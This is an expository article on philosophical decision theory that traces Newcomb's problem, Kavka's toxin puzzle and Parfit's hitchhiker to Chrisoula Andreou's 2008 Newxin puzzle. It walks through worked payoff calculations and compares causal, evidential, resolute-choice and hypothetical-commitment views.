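# The Newxin Puzzle: Chrisoula Andreou's Combination of Newcomb's Problem and the Toxin Puzzle

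## Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, 1969 to 1983

The Newxin puzzle is a thought experiment about practical rationality, or how to choose well given one's aims. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Chrisoula Andreou (2008) directed it at philosophers who want to revise the usual theory of rational choice so that rational people succeed more often. Andreou argued that their approach leads to a more radical revision than the debate had suggested. The name combines Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, two older thought experiments in which people seem to lose a fortune because they are rational.

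### The standard picture

On what Andreou calls the standard picture, a rational agent takes whichever available option best serves her ends at the time of choice. Her earlier plans matter only if they change what her current options will bring her. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls the same view "straightforward maximization" and distinguishes two commitments in it: the agent looks for the best option, and she judges what is best from her standpoint at the moment of decision.

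Her ends need not be selfish. Greene points out that the problem described below also arises for a utilitarian who wants the money to go to an effective charity.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised the problem named after him. Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 and introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), where he asked the reader to imagine a being she trusts almost completely to predict her choices. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, assigned a number to that trust, which makes calculations easier.

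In their version, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 90% of the time has already forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone. She knows all of this except what he forecast.

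| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she treats her own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If she takes one box, he has probably foreseen it, and there is a 90% chance that the million is there. If she takes both, the chance is 10%. The average payoffs are then:

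- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory. An agent who follows it picks the act A with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes w, of Cr(w | A) × U(w). Here Cr(w | A) is her degree of belief that w will occur given that she performs A, and U(w) is how much she values w. Greene calls this sum the "news value" of the act, meaning how glad she would be to learn that she had done it. By Greene's figure, when the stakes are simply sums of money, the predictor only has to be more than 50.05% accurate for taking one box to have the higher expected utility.

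But the predictor has already either put the million in the box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. Let p be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, as the table also shows column by column. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates taking one.

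Causal decision theorists make this second calculation. They weigh outcomes by what an act would bring about and ignore what it merely indicates. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first printed in 1978, started from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. In the expected utility formula, they replace the probability of outcome w given that she does A with the probability that w *would* follow if she did A.

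The two camps can agree on a formula and still disagree about which table to apply it to. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential theorists want the columns to be probabilistically independent of the act, while causal theorists want them to be causally independent of it. The columns above satisfy the causal theorist. Schmidtz and Wright also draw a table with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". These have probabilities of 90% and 10% whichever act she chooses, so they satisfy the evidential theorist. Neither act dominates the other in this table.

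Schmidtz and Wright retell a medical case of Nozick's that supports the causal side. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease that goes with a genetic leaning towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe cannot change who his father is. The evidential calculation works so well in ordinary life because an act that is correlated with a good result usually helps to produce it. In Joe's case the act does not help to produce the result, and the same is true by stipulation in Newcomb's problem. Schmidtz and Wright add the sensible qualification that someone who cannot rule out that her choice affects the prediction has reason to take only one box.

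Nozick reported that nearly everyone found the answer obvious but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% favoring both boxes and 31.2% favoring one, according to Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

### The open version

This dispute matters less to the standard picture than it might seem. Greene observes that causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate expected utility but agree that a rational agent maximizes it at the time of choice. Both accept the standard picture, and both end up poor if the story is changed slightly.

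In Gibbard and Harper's variant, the agent takes the contents of the opaque box and sees what she has before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Greene calls this an open Newcomb problem and the original a closed one. Others call the variant transparent. If she has found the million, taking the $1,000 gives her $1,001,000 and leaving it gives her $1,000,000. If she has found nothing, taking the $1,000 gives her $1,000 and leaving it gives her $0.

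A causal theorist still takes the extra $1,000. An evidential theorist now takes it too, because she has seen whether the million is in the box and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Whichever act she considers, the probability of the million is 1 if she saw it and 0 if she did not. A good predictor can foresee that both agents will take the $1,000, so he will usually have left out the million. The people who usually find the million are those who would leave the $1,000.

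Greene turns the change of mind into an argument against evidential decision theory. In the closed version, the agent knows that the box is either full or empty, and that in either case she would take the $1,000 if she could see inside. Yet she declines it while the box is closed. Greene concludes that a satisfactory theory must give the same answer in both versions. A committed evidential theorist need not accept this requirement, because on her view what matters is what a choice indicates, and once the box is open, the choice no longer indicates what is inside.

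### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis (1981), who favored taking both boxes, records in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly with a thousand, and one-boxers think this shows that taking both is a mistake.

Lewis answers that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not in the box when they chose and the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. He adopts Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will become rich. Since the money is in place before the choice, Lewis prefers to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded".

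Lewis then admits that his opponents do not have to accept this moral. Suppose the predictor tells the agent, who believes him, that he will leave the million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally *by evidential standards*. Because $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, taking one box is irrational by those standards when it raises the probability of the million by less than 0.001. But if taking one box is irrational, the predictor rewards one-boxers, so the million is nearly certain given one box and nearly impossible given two, which makes taking one box rational. If taking both is irrational, he rewards two-boxers, which makes taking both rational. If the two choices tie, he never leaves the million, and the extra $1,000 breaks the tie. Every case ends in contradiction, so the story is impossible. An evidential theorist can therefore never be sure, as she chooses, that the rational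 choice will leave her poor. She can go on treating wealth as a sign of rationality while the causal theorist goes on denying that it is one, a result Lewis regretfully calls a standoff.

The open version helps the causal theorists a little. According to Greene, Gibbard and Harper introduced it to answer the taunt, because evidential theorists end up poor in it too. Lewis's proof does not protect them, since it concerns what an agent expects while she is choosing, and in the open version the loss has already happened by then. Evidential theorists do have a reply. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a character named Erica, who knew that her box was empty, says that she and a man who knew that his was full faced different choices, so his greater wealth proves nothing against her. She thinks the taunt is fair only between people with the same options and evidence.

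Greene also objects to Lewis's answer. The predictor rewards a choice, whatever reasoning leads to it. Someone who would feel terrible about taking the $1,000 might rationally leave it, and the predictor would reward her like anyone else who did. That seems right, so it is imprecise to say that the predictor rewards irrationality. But the objection doesn't answer Lewis's other point, that the million is already out of the two-boxer's reach when she chooses.

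### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) described an eccentric billionaire who shows an agent a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The case uses a brain scanner that she trusts, rather than a predictor, to detect whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to be paid. The money will be in her account hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

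She cannot win the million by planning to form the intention, collect the money and pour the toxin away, because if that is her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink. She might decide that she must really drink it, since a million dollars is well worth a day's illness. But by ten in the morning the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking the toxin that afternoon cannot change that. Planning to intend tonight to drink and then change her mind after midnight also fails, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink either. Kavka says that at most she intends to intend.

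Her son suggests that she commit herself to drinking. She could promise somebody that she will drink, sign away her fortune to the political party she likes least if she does not, or hire a hitman to kill her if the vial is still full. The billionaire's contract excludes all such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. (Greene cites Edward McClennen's objection that they might not have worked anyway, because making sure that she *will* drink does not by itself make a person *intend* to.) Finally she remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier winners were exactly the people who drank. She learns that she is the first to receive the offer or, in Kavka's alternative ending, that past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and repeating "I will drink that toxin".

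People form simple intentions all day, so it is puzzling that she cannot form this one, or can form it only with extreme difficulty, when it would earn her a million dollars. Fear of the toxin is not the obstacle, since she would gladly drink it for the money. Kavka thinks intentions are better understood as dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, than as commands one gives oneself. These reasons are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If an intention were a self-command, she could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But she already knows that when the afternoon comes she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so she has no basis for the intention. Kavka compares this to belief. Nobody can believe that it is raining because someone has offered a prize for believing it, since belief depends on evidence, and intention depends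 on reasons for action in the same way.

She does have an excellent reason to *have* the intention. Kavka thinks the confusion comes from judging an intention in two ways, by what she gains from having it and by whether the intended act makes sense. The two judgments usually agree, but here they conflict, so she either drinks for no reason, fails to form an intention that would win her a million dollars, or talks herself out of a true belief, such as the belief that the money does not depend on drinking.

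Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups the toxin puzzle with other "autonomous benefit cases", in which a person benefits from forming an intention rather than from carrying it out. Andreou explains that in such cases, someone who always chooses the action that best serves her concerns does worse than someone willing to stick to a plan that was good to adopt. Revisionists drew on this contrast in trying to change the standard picture.

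Greene does not think the toxin puzzle belongs in the case against the standard picture. The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays according to its forecast of what the agent will do. An agent who fits the standard picture would choose to have the intention before midnight, if she could, and choose to drop it afterward, so Greene gives her as good a chance of the million as anyone. This assumes that she can choose to have the intention, which Kavka denies. If Kavka is right, she loses the money in much the same way as in the open Newcomb problem. The predictor in that problem can tell that she will take the $1,000, while in the toxin puzzle she can tell that she won't drink the toxin, and knowing this prevents her from forming the intention.

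## Proposals to make rational agents succeed, 1986 to 2004

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Revisionists have a more ordinary example than the toxin puzzle. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Greene quotes, Derek Parfit described a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. She offers the only other driver nearby, a stranger, a large reward for taking her home, but she cannot pay until they get there. She also cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away.

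Suppose the reward is $1,000 and she cares only about getting home and keeping her money. Once she is home, she no longer needs the stranger's help, so on the standard picture she should keep the $1,000. She knows this while she is still in the desert, so if she promises to pay she will be lying, and the stranger will notice and leave her there. Greene adds that, for the story to work, she must not care about keeping promises, she must have no way of irrevocably committing herself to pay, and the stranger must be unable to make a refusal cost her $1,000 or more.

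Greene also supplies figures. Let the rescue be worth $1,000,000 to her, and let the stranger have a 90% chance of rescuing someone who would pay and a 10% chance of rescuing someone who would not. The average results are then:

- a driver who would pay: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100
- a driver who would not pay: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Greene classes Parfit's case as an open Newcomb problem, in which the stranger is the predictor and the rescue replaces the million. The stranded driver learns what the stranger predicted when he lets her into his car, and only later decides whether to pay him the $1,000. Parfit traced her trouble to the stranger's ability to detect her beliefs. Other philosophers told similar stories about people whose dispositions or intentions others can detect. But all of these can change on the way home, and Greene points out that the stranger cares about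 them only as evidence of whether she will pay.

Such predictions are common. Greene's examples include decisions about tenure, marriage and parole. Another is a runner who cannot face her usual four laps and makes a deal with herself to run only three. If she predicts that after the third lap she will think it best to run the fourth, the deal loses its appeal and she gets no exercise.

### Gauthier on dispositions and plans

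David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contains one of the best-known proposals for helping people like the driver. Gauthier assessed dispositions to choose, whereas the standard picture assesses single choices. By his criterion, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would if she had any other disposition. Gauthier called a person who follows the standard picture a straightforward maximizer. His alternative, the constrained maximizer, will pass up a gain now if planning to pass it up would have been best for her. When other people can tell the two apart, the constrained maximizer gets the ride home.

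This shows only that the disposition is worth having. Gauthier also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, so the driver should pay.

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, objects to that step. He argues that whether it is rational to acquire an attitude is a separate question from whether the attitude itself is rational. Someone who is sure that only people who do not want wealth get it would do well to lose her desire for wealth, but the desire may still be rational, given what wealth is and what it makes possible. Similarly, the driver could have an excellent reason to become a person who pays but no reason to pay. Sobel also doubts that the constrained disposition is always more profitable, because Gauthier's comparison treats other people's dispositions as fixed when they may depend on the agent's.

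Parfit thought the step had an absurd consequence. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he retells his story of two people on a desert island who can read each other's characters. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. She makes herself into someone who ignores threats, which she can reasonably expect to be best for her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for her to refuse, even though she knows he will kill them both. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion and later revised his view.

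Greene restates Gauthier's idea in terms of plans, citing the 1986 book and the 1989 paper "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor". If an agent at time *t*₀ would maximize expected utility by following a plan that includes doing A at a later time *t*₁, then at *t*₁ she should do A. In the desert, the driver's best plan is to pay once she is home, so at home she should pay. In the toxin puzzle, the agent's best plan before midnight is to intend to drink and then drink, so the next day she should drink.

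The formula does not specify *t*₀. The driver's best plan, once the stranger has taken her home, is to keep the money. If *t*₀ falls after the ride, the proposal gives the same answer as the standard picture. Gauthier's later work and McClennen's theory avoid this problem by tying the assessment to something the agent herself did beforehand.

### Gauthier on assurances

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ripe next week and her neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But she is selling her farm and retiring to Florida, and she has no particular feeling for her neighbour. Once he has helped her, helping him would take work and bring her no benefit. Since both of them know this, they harvest alone. She would like to sincerely assure him that she will return the help, but she cannot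 while she believes she will have sufficient reason not to.

A defender of the standard picture can say that the agent has done as well as a rational person could. Gauthier finds this unsatisfying because rationality is supposed to guide her choice among the things she can do, not limit what she can do, as her strength or talent for deception might. If acting successfully on her reasons makes her life go worse, he suspects that the account of her reasons is wrong.

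Gauthier's opponent might advise the farmer to convince herself, falsely, that returning the help is rational. She could then give the assurance and bring in her crops. Gauthier agrees that this could work, but he sees no need to call such a useful way of thinking irrational. He proposes to judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on a person's life, including both the acts it makes possible and the acts it leads her to choose. A farmer who takes her assurances seriously when the time comes to keep them can give them, so both her way of deliberating and the help she returns are rational.

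Not every assurance deserves to be kept, however, and Gauthier tries several rules before settling on one. If people had to keep every assurance, someone who rashly promised to attend an unimportant meeting would have to go even when she needed the time to prepare for a crucial interview. He then considers excusing people from assurances that were irrational to give. But under this rule, a buyer who offered $100 for something she should have known the owner would sell for $50 could take it and pay nothing, on the grounds that her offer was irrational. An owner who knew she reasoned this way would not deal with her.

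Gauthier proposes that the agent compare keeping her assurance with never having given one. She should keep it if she now expects to be at least as well off by keeping it as she would have been without giving it. Otherwise, the assurance was foolish, and she should do whatever is now best. The buyer must therefore pay her $100, provided the object is worth that much to her, and the person with the interview can skip the meeting.

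By this test the driver should pay, because being home and $1,000 poorer is better than promising nothing and being stuck in the desert. The agent in the toxin puzzle should drink, because getting a million dollars and being ill for a day is better than neither.

Gauthier knows that drinking the toxin strikes some people as mad. He asks them to imagine that the agent could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If this were the least unpleasant way to convince the donor that she intended to drink, it would be worth a million dollars to her. Simply deciding to drink would be better still, since it would spare her the night on the couch. His opponents can agree that deciding to drink is the best thing she could do, if she can do it, and still insist that drinking is irrational. Gauthier answers that she would then have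 to outwit her own rationality.

Gauthier's test works less well for threats. Suppose two neighbours share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it unless the other does his part. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she has a ruined lane. Had she made no threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. Carrying out the threat therefore fails the test, and if she can see this in advance, she cannot make the threat sincerely. This was awkward for Gauthier, who had defended the rationality of deterrence in earlier papers. He used to think that an agent should carry out a threat if she could confirm that making it had been a good bet. He now objects that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it did not serve her aim.

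Assurances that involve risk raise the same difficulty. In Gauthier's example, the farmer's life will have a value of 5 if she gets no help. If she gets help and returns it, she has an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0, which averages 6.4, so giving an assurance looks worthwhile. But if she is unlucky, keeping the assurance will leave her with 0 instead of the 5 she would have had without it, so by Gauthier's test she should break it. The most she can sincerely promise is to return the help if she is lucky. That promise is worth an average of 8 to her neighbour, who can have 9 by not helping her, so he refuses. An unconditional promise would have been worth 10 to him.

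Gauthier's remedy is to let people adopt general policies. Someone with a policy of giving such assurances, or of making threats, weighs following through against never having had the policy, so she can accept an occasional loss if the policy pays overall. But she should not carry out a threat that would bring disaster on herself, because no policy could have earned her enough to make up for it. Parfit's islander could presumably hand over the coconut for the same reason, as long as she would rather give in to threats than die. Gauthier concedes that no theory can ensure that an agent's choices look best from every point in time. Greene judges that the 1994 view serves people well in Newcomb-like problems about assurances but badly in those about threats.

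The 1994 view also depends on an actual commitment. Gauthier says the agent should check whether she has done something, such as giving a sincere assurance, that she could not have done while intending what she is now tempted to do. If she has not, she should take the option that now serves her best, as the standard picture requires.

### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), also wanted rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability". Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, uses McClennen's terms to explain what goes wrong for the agent the billionaire approaches. If she were "myopic", she would consider only her present wish to win the million by intending to drink. Because she is "sophisticated", she also foresees that tomorrow she will prefer not to drink, so she cannot form the intention.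 Resolute choice is meant to solve this problem.

On Greene's account of resolute choice, the driver in the desert compares her possible plans before the stranger makes up his mind. She finds that a plan of paying has the highest expected utility and resolves to follow it. When she gets home, keeping the money would serve her better, but she pays because she resolved to. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor that she drops when she recognizes the best plan. She later judges her options from the standpoint of that moment, which fixes the *t*₀ that Gauthier's formula left open. Usually nothing changes between the resolution and the act, and a resolute chooser behaves like anyone else.

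Nothing forces the driver to carry out her resolution, and once she is home she could keep the $1,000. This distinguishes resolute choice from self-binding, in which she does something beforehand that causes or compels her to pay.

McClennen's objection to Kavka, that being bound to drink is not the same as intending to, depends on this difference. On Gauthier's couch, the toxin would flow into her mouth whatever she intended. Gauthier seems to have seen the problem, because he stipulates that the donor must accept the couch as evidence of an intention and not regard it as a way to avoid having one. The stipulation would be unnecessary in what Greene calls a "newcombized" toxin puzzle. There the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that she will drink, so being tied to the couch would be enough to win the money.

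Like the 1994 version of Gauthier's theory, resolute choice needs an actual commitment. A driver who never made the resolution should do the same thing under McClennen's theory as under the standard picture.

### From intention to action

Suppose the agent has somehow formed the intention to drink, and the million is in her account. Gauthier thinks that because she had good reason to intend to drink, she now has a reason to drink. The principle behind this, as Levy states it, is that if it is rational to intend to do something later, and the circumstances turn out as expected, then it is rational to do it, whatever one prefers by then.

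Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on intentions and planning, rejects this principle. Levy cites several of his works, including "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998). Bratman does suggest that intentions are "framework reasons", which help determine what options a person should consider. But if the principle is false, a rational planner may sometimes drop an intention that she had good reason to form, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Bratman also doubts that the million gives her a good reason to intend to drink. He thinks it instead gives her a reason to *cause herself* to have that intention.

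A defender of the principle could say that she made herself a promise by forming the intention. Levy replies that a promise made to oneself to get rich creates no moral obligation. At most it gives her a practical reason to drink, which is weaker than her practical reason to avoid a day of pain.

Levy's main argument starts from Gauthier's comparison of two courses of action, which are intending to drink and then drinking, or doing neither. Gauthier prefers the course with the better outcome. He leaves out intending to drink and then not drinking because, like Kavka, he thinks the agent cannot plan to change her mind. Levy accepts the comparison but asks why the act of drinking should not be judged in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of leaving the toxin alone. On that comparison, drinking only adds a day of pain. Perhaps the agent does better in life by sticking to rational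 courses of action, but it does not follow that every act in them is rational. Levy is willing to say that the course is rational and the drinking is not.

Levy points out that Gauthier cannot reply that she would profit from believing his principle, since Gauthier himself holds that the benefits of a belief are no evidence that it is true.

Levy is a little quick to say that Gauthier offers no real argument for judging an act by the course of action it belongs to. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier argues that particular acts have no standard of their own comparable to truth for beliefs, so an act's rationality can come only from the way of deliberating that produced it. But he still has to assume that a way of deliberating is rational because it is profitable to have. Sobel had already denied this for dispositions, and someone who agrees with Sobel will not be persuaded by Gauthier's argument.

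### Self-binding

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the standard picture in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (2004), which Greene discusses in both works. In one of their cases, Satan's Apple, an agent faces an infinite series of decisions and makes the best choice available each time, but the choices together lead to disaster. An agent could escape such situations if her present choices could control her later ones. The driver would likewise be safe if she had a drug or a device that would make her pay. Using it is consistent with the standard picture, because it improves her chance of rescue and is therefore her best option in the desert. They conclude that rational people who lose out in these cases are being punished for being unable to bind themselves, not for being irrational.

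Greene replies with a parody. A driver who could charm anyone into doing what she wanted would get home however little the stranger expected to be paid. If the first argument is sound, the driver seems equally to be punished for lacking charm, and for lacking any other ability that would have got her out of the desert. Greene concludes that she is punished for the decision she is likely to make, because the stranger cares about whether she will pay, not whether she can bind herself. A driver with a binding device also faces a different decision problem, since she has an option that Parfit's driver lacks.

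This is a good reply to the claim about what the driver is punished for, but defenders of the standard picture can drop that claim and accept that rational people will sometimes do worse than others. Greene recommends this answer to anyone who thinks only the effects of individual acts matter. Greene also suspects that Arntzenius and his colleagues looked for something else to blame because they too felt that a theory of rationality should not lead people to disaster.

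Like an assurance or a resolution, self-binding works only if the driver does it before the stranger decides whether to rescue her.

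## The Newxin puzzle, 2008

In the puzzle that Andreou published in June 2008, the agent cannot make a resolution or give an assurance before the prediction, because she does not know it is coming. Greene describes Newxin puzzles as open Newcomb problems in which nobody forewarns the agent of the prediction. By the time she hears about the arrangement, the predictor has made his forecast and she can see the result.

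Andreou cites seven works, including Gauthier's "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" and *Assure and Threaten*, and McClennen's "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules" (1997). Andreou's earlier article "Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning" (2004) took no side between the standard picture and Gauthier and McClennen's view that it can be rational to stick to an intention that is disadvantageous to carry out. The Newxin puzzle is a problem for their view because an agent can't stick to an intention she never formed.

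### From the toxin puzzle to Newxin

Three changes to Kavka's story produce a case that fits Greene's description. The case is a reconstruction, and its sums are illustrative.

First, as in Greene's "newcombized" version, the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that the agent will drink the toxin the next afternoon, rather than if she intends to drink it. This removes Kavka's question of whether a person can intend to do something that she expects to have no reason to do.

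Greene thinks the puzzle is a problem for the standard picture only after this change. A person who follows that picture does worse than other people only if the story attaches consequences to what she *will* choose later, or *would* choose if she had the chance. Greene argues that only reliable prediction can do this, apart from some cases involving infinities, such as Satan's Apple. Kavka's billionaire pays a person for her state of mind at midnight, not for a later choice. In the newcombized version, she loses the million because she would refuse to drink.

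A mere correlation between choices and bad results would not have this effect. Greene discusses a well-known case in which a brain lesion that develops at random causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, but no one avoids the lesion by being the sort of person who would turn down a cigarette. A person who smokes because she enjoys it is therefore no worse off for choosing that way.

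In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) emphasizes what the two older puzzles have in common. He argues that both show a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. This is compatible with Greene's view, because Burgess compares the agent's reasons, while Greene compares how well different agents do.

The next change is that the agent looks at her bank balance before she decides. Kavka's agent would learn little by looking, because she already knows what she intended at midnight. With a predictor, she learns from the balance what he forecast. As in other open Newcomb problems, this removes the evidential theorist's reason to drink, so neither she nor the causal theorist drinks the toxin.

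Finally, she gets no warning. If she had heard about the offer before midnight, she could have resolved to drink or promised someone that she would. But she first hears of it after the money has or hasn't been deposited, so she has made no commitment to honour.

Greene quotes a version of Newcomb's problem, by the decision theorist James Joyce, that needs very little alteration. On a Monday, a psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He says that on Friday he put $1,000,000 in her account if he expected her to refuse. Greene opens the problem by letting her check her balance on her phone before she answers. With Kavka's toxin in place of the $1,000, the story goes like this:

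On Monday afternoon, a stranger hands the agent a vial. He tells her that on Friday he predicted whether she would drink it, and that he put $1,000,000 in her account if he thought she would. She checks her phone and sees the money in her account. She can keep it whatever she does, and she may hand the vial back.

### What drinkers and refusers earn

Suppose that the toxin is as bad for her as losing $1,000, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who drink and about people who refuse. Some people would drink whatever their phones showed, and others would refuse whatever their phones showed. On average they receive:

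- drinkers: 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $899,000
- refusers: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Yet at the moment of choice, the agent gains nothing by drinking and loses the equivalent of $1,000. If she has found the million, she ends up with the equivalent of $999,000 by drinking and $1,000,000 by refusing. If she has found nothing, she loses the equivalent of $1,000 by drinking and nothing by refusing. The one in ten refusers whom the predictor misjudges do best, because they get the million and stay well.

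The phrase "whatever their phones showed" matters to the calculation because the predictor would be right either way about someone who would drink only if she found the money. If he expects her to drink, he pays her and she drinks. If he expects her to refuse, he pays nothing and she refuses. We therefore can't tell from his 90% record how often he pays people like her. We could if he instead forecast what she would do *on finding the money*. If he were right about this 90% of the time, her average would be 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100, slightly more than the drinkers get, because she would avoid the illness whenever she had not been paid.

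The predictor does not need to be nearly so good. If he is right with probability r, drinkers do better than refusers when

r × $1,000,000 − $1,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,000,

which simplifies to r > 0.5005. This is the same threshold that Greene gives for Newcomb's problem. In general, for a reward M and a toxin as bad as losing c, drinkers do better when r is greater than 1/2 + c/(2M). A toxin as bad as losing $200,000 would require a predictor who was right more than 60% of the time. These figures count every dollar as equally valuable. As Greene notes for Newcomb's problem, the threshold is somewhat higher if additional money matters less to someone who already has a lot.

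If the predictor is equally accurate whether or not the agent is warned, agents who drink have the same average payoff in both cases, and each loses the same $1,000 by drinking.

### The argument for a more radical revision

Andreou concludes that the revisionist approach leads to a more radical picture of practical rationality than the debate had suggested. One way to reconstruct the argument is this:

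1. Suppose that a forewarned agent resolves to drink and then finds the million. Drinking no longer serves her ends best, but revisionists say that it is still rational.
2. Their reason is success. People who drink in such cases do better on average than people who follow the standard picture, and revisionists think that rationality should not be a handicap.
3. When there is no warning, people who drink do better by the same amount, although they have resolved on nothing.
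4. So if success is a good reason to call drinking rational when there was a warning, it is an equally good reason when there was none.

A revisionist who relies on success must therefore hold that it can be rational for someone to make herself ill to follow a plan she never made.

Greene cites Andreou's paper for the point behind the third step, that rules requiring an actual commitment sometimes have worse results than rules that do not. On McClennen's theory, a resolute chooser whom the stranger surprises on Monday has no resolution to carry out, so she hands back the vial. People like her average $100,000, the same as followers of the standard picture, which McClennen hoped to replace.

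Under a *hypothetical-commitment view*, she should follow the plan that would have been best to make before the prediction, whether or not she made it. The table compares this view's implications with those of the other theories. In the last two columns, the agent has found the million and is still free to refuse.

| | Forewarned, before the prediction | Forewarned, after finding the million | Not forewarned, after finding the million |
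|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | Bind herself to drink, if she can | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidential theory | Bind herself to drink, if she can | Refuse | Refuse |
| Resolute choice | Resolve to drink | Drink | Refuse |
| Hypothetical commitment | Plan to drink | Drink | Drink |

A warning helps causal and evidential theorists only in the first column. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper that proposes a rival to both theories, points out that in the open Newcomb problem, agents of either kind would commit themselves to leaving the $1,000 if they had advance notice.

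Like Greene, *Functional Decision Theory* equates leaving the $1,000 with paying the stranger in Parfit's desert story. It suggests that paying may seem more sensible because death in the desert is vivid or because the story has moral overtones. The two choices are equivalent if only the payoffs and the predictor's reliability matter. But for a resolute chooser, it also matters whether she knew about the prediction beforehand. Parfit's stranded driver knows that the stranger is judging whether she would pay, and she has time to resolve to do so. Suppose instead that he finds her unconscious, guesses from what he knows of her that she would pay, and takes her home. When she wakes up, he explains what he did and asks for $1,000. She has made no resolution and, as in the original story, doesn't care about gratitude or fairness. On McClennen's theory, she should keep her money, even though people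 who would pay are still the ones who get rescued.

Earlier revisionists may not all have overlooked this kind of case. Greene's restatement of Gauthier's early proposal does not require the agent to have adopted the plan that was best at the earlier time. If that time falls before the prediction, the formula implies that the surprised agent should drink. Greene admits to taking a few liberties with Gauthier's wording, so it would be rash to conclude that Gauthier had already accepted the radical view in the 1980s. But the argument is a stronger objection to *Assure and Threaten*, which holds that an agent who has given no assurance should simply take her best option.

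### Stopping at actual commitments

Revisionists might reply that the resolution itself gives the forewarned agent her reason to drink. The surprised agent made no resolution, so she has no such reason, and the revision need not cover her case.

The difficulty is explaining why a resolution gives her a reason. Greene quotes one argument that it does, as summarized by the philosopher John Broome, who was criticizing it. The argument is that intentions are reasons because our lives will go better if they are. Greene thinks that it fails even on its own practical terms, because people who wait for an actual intention do badly when a prediction takes them by surprise. This goes a little too far. People's lives might still go better if they treated their intentions as reasons than if they followed the standard picture. They would do better still, at least in cases like Newxin, if they also followed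 plans that they had never formed. So the practical argument can favor treating intentions as reasons over the standard picture without supporting the view that only actual intentions count.

A more careful reply uses an analogy with promises. The usefulness of keeping promises may explain why people should keep the promises they have made. Nobody thinks that a person must also keep promises she never made, even if making them would have been useful. Perhaps success justifies the practice of honouring resolutions in the same way, and the practice applies only to someone who has made a resolution.

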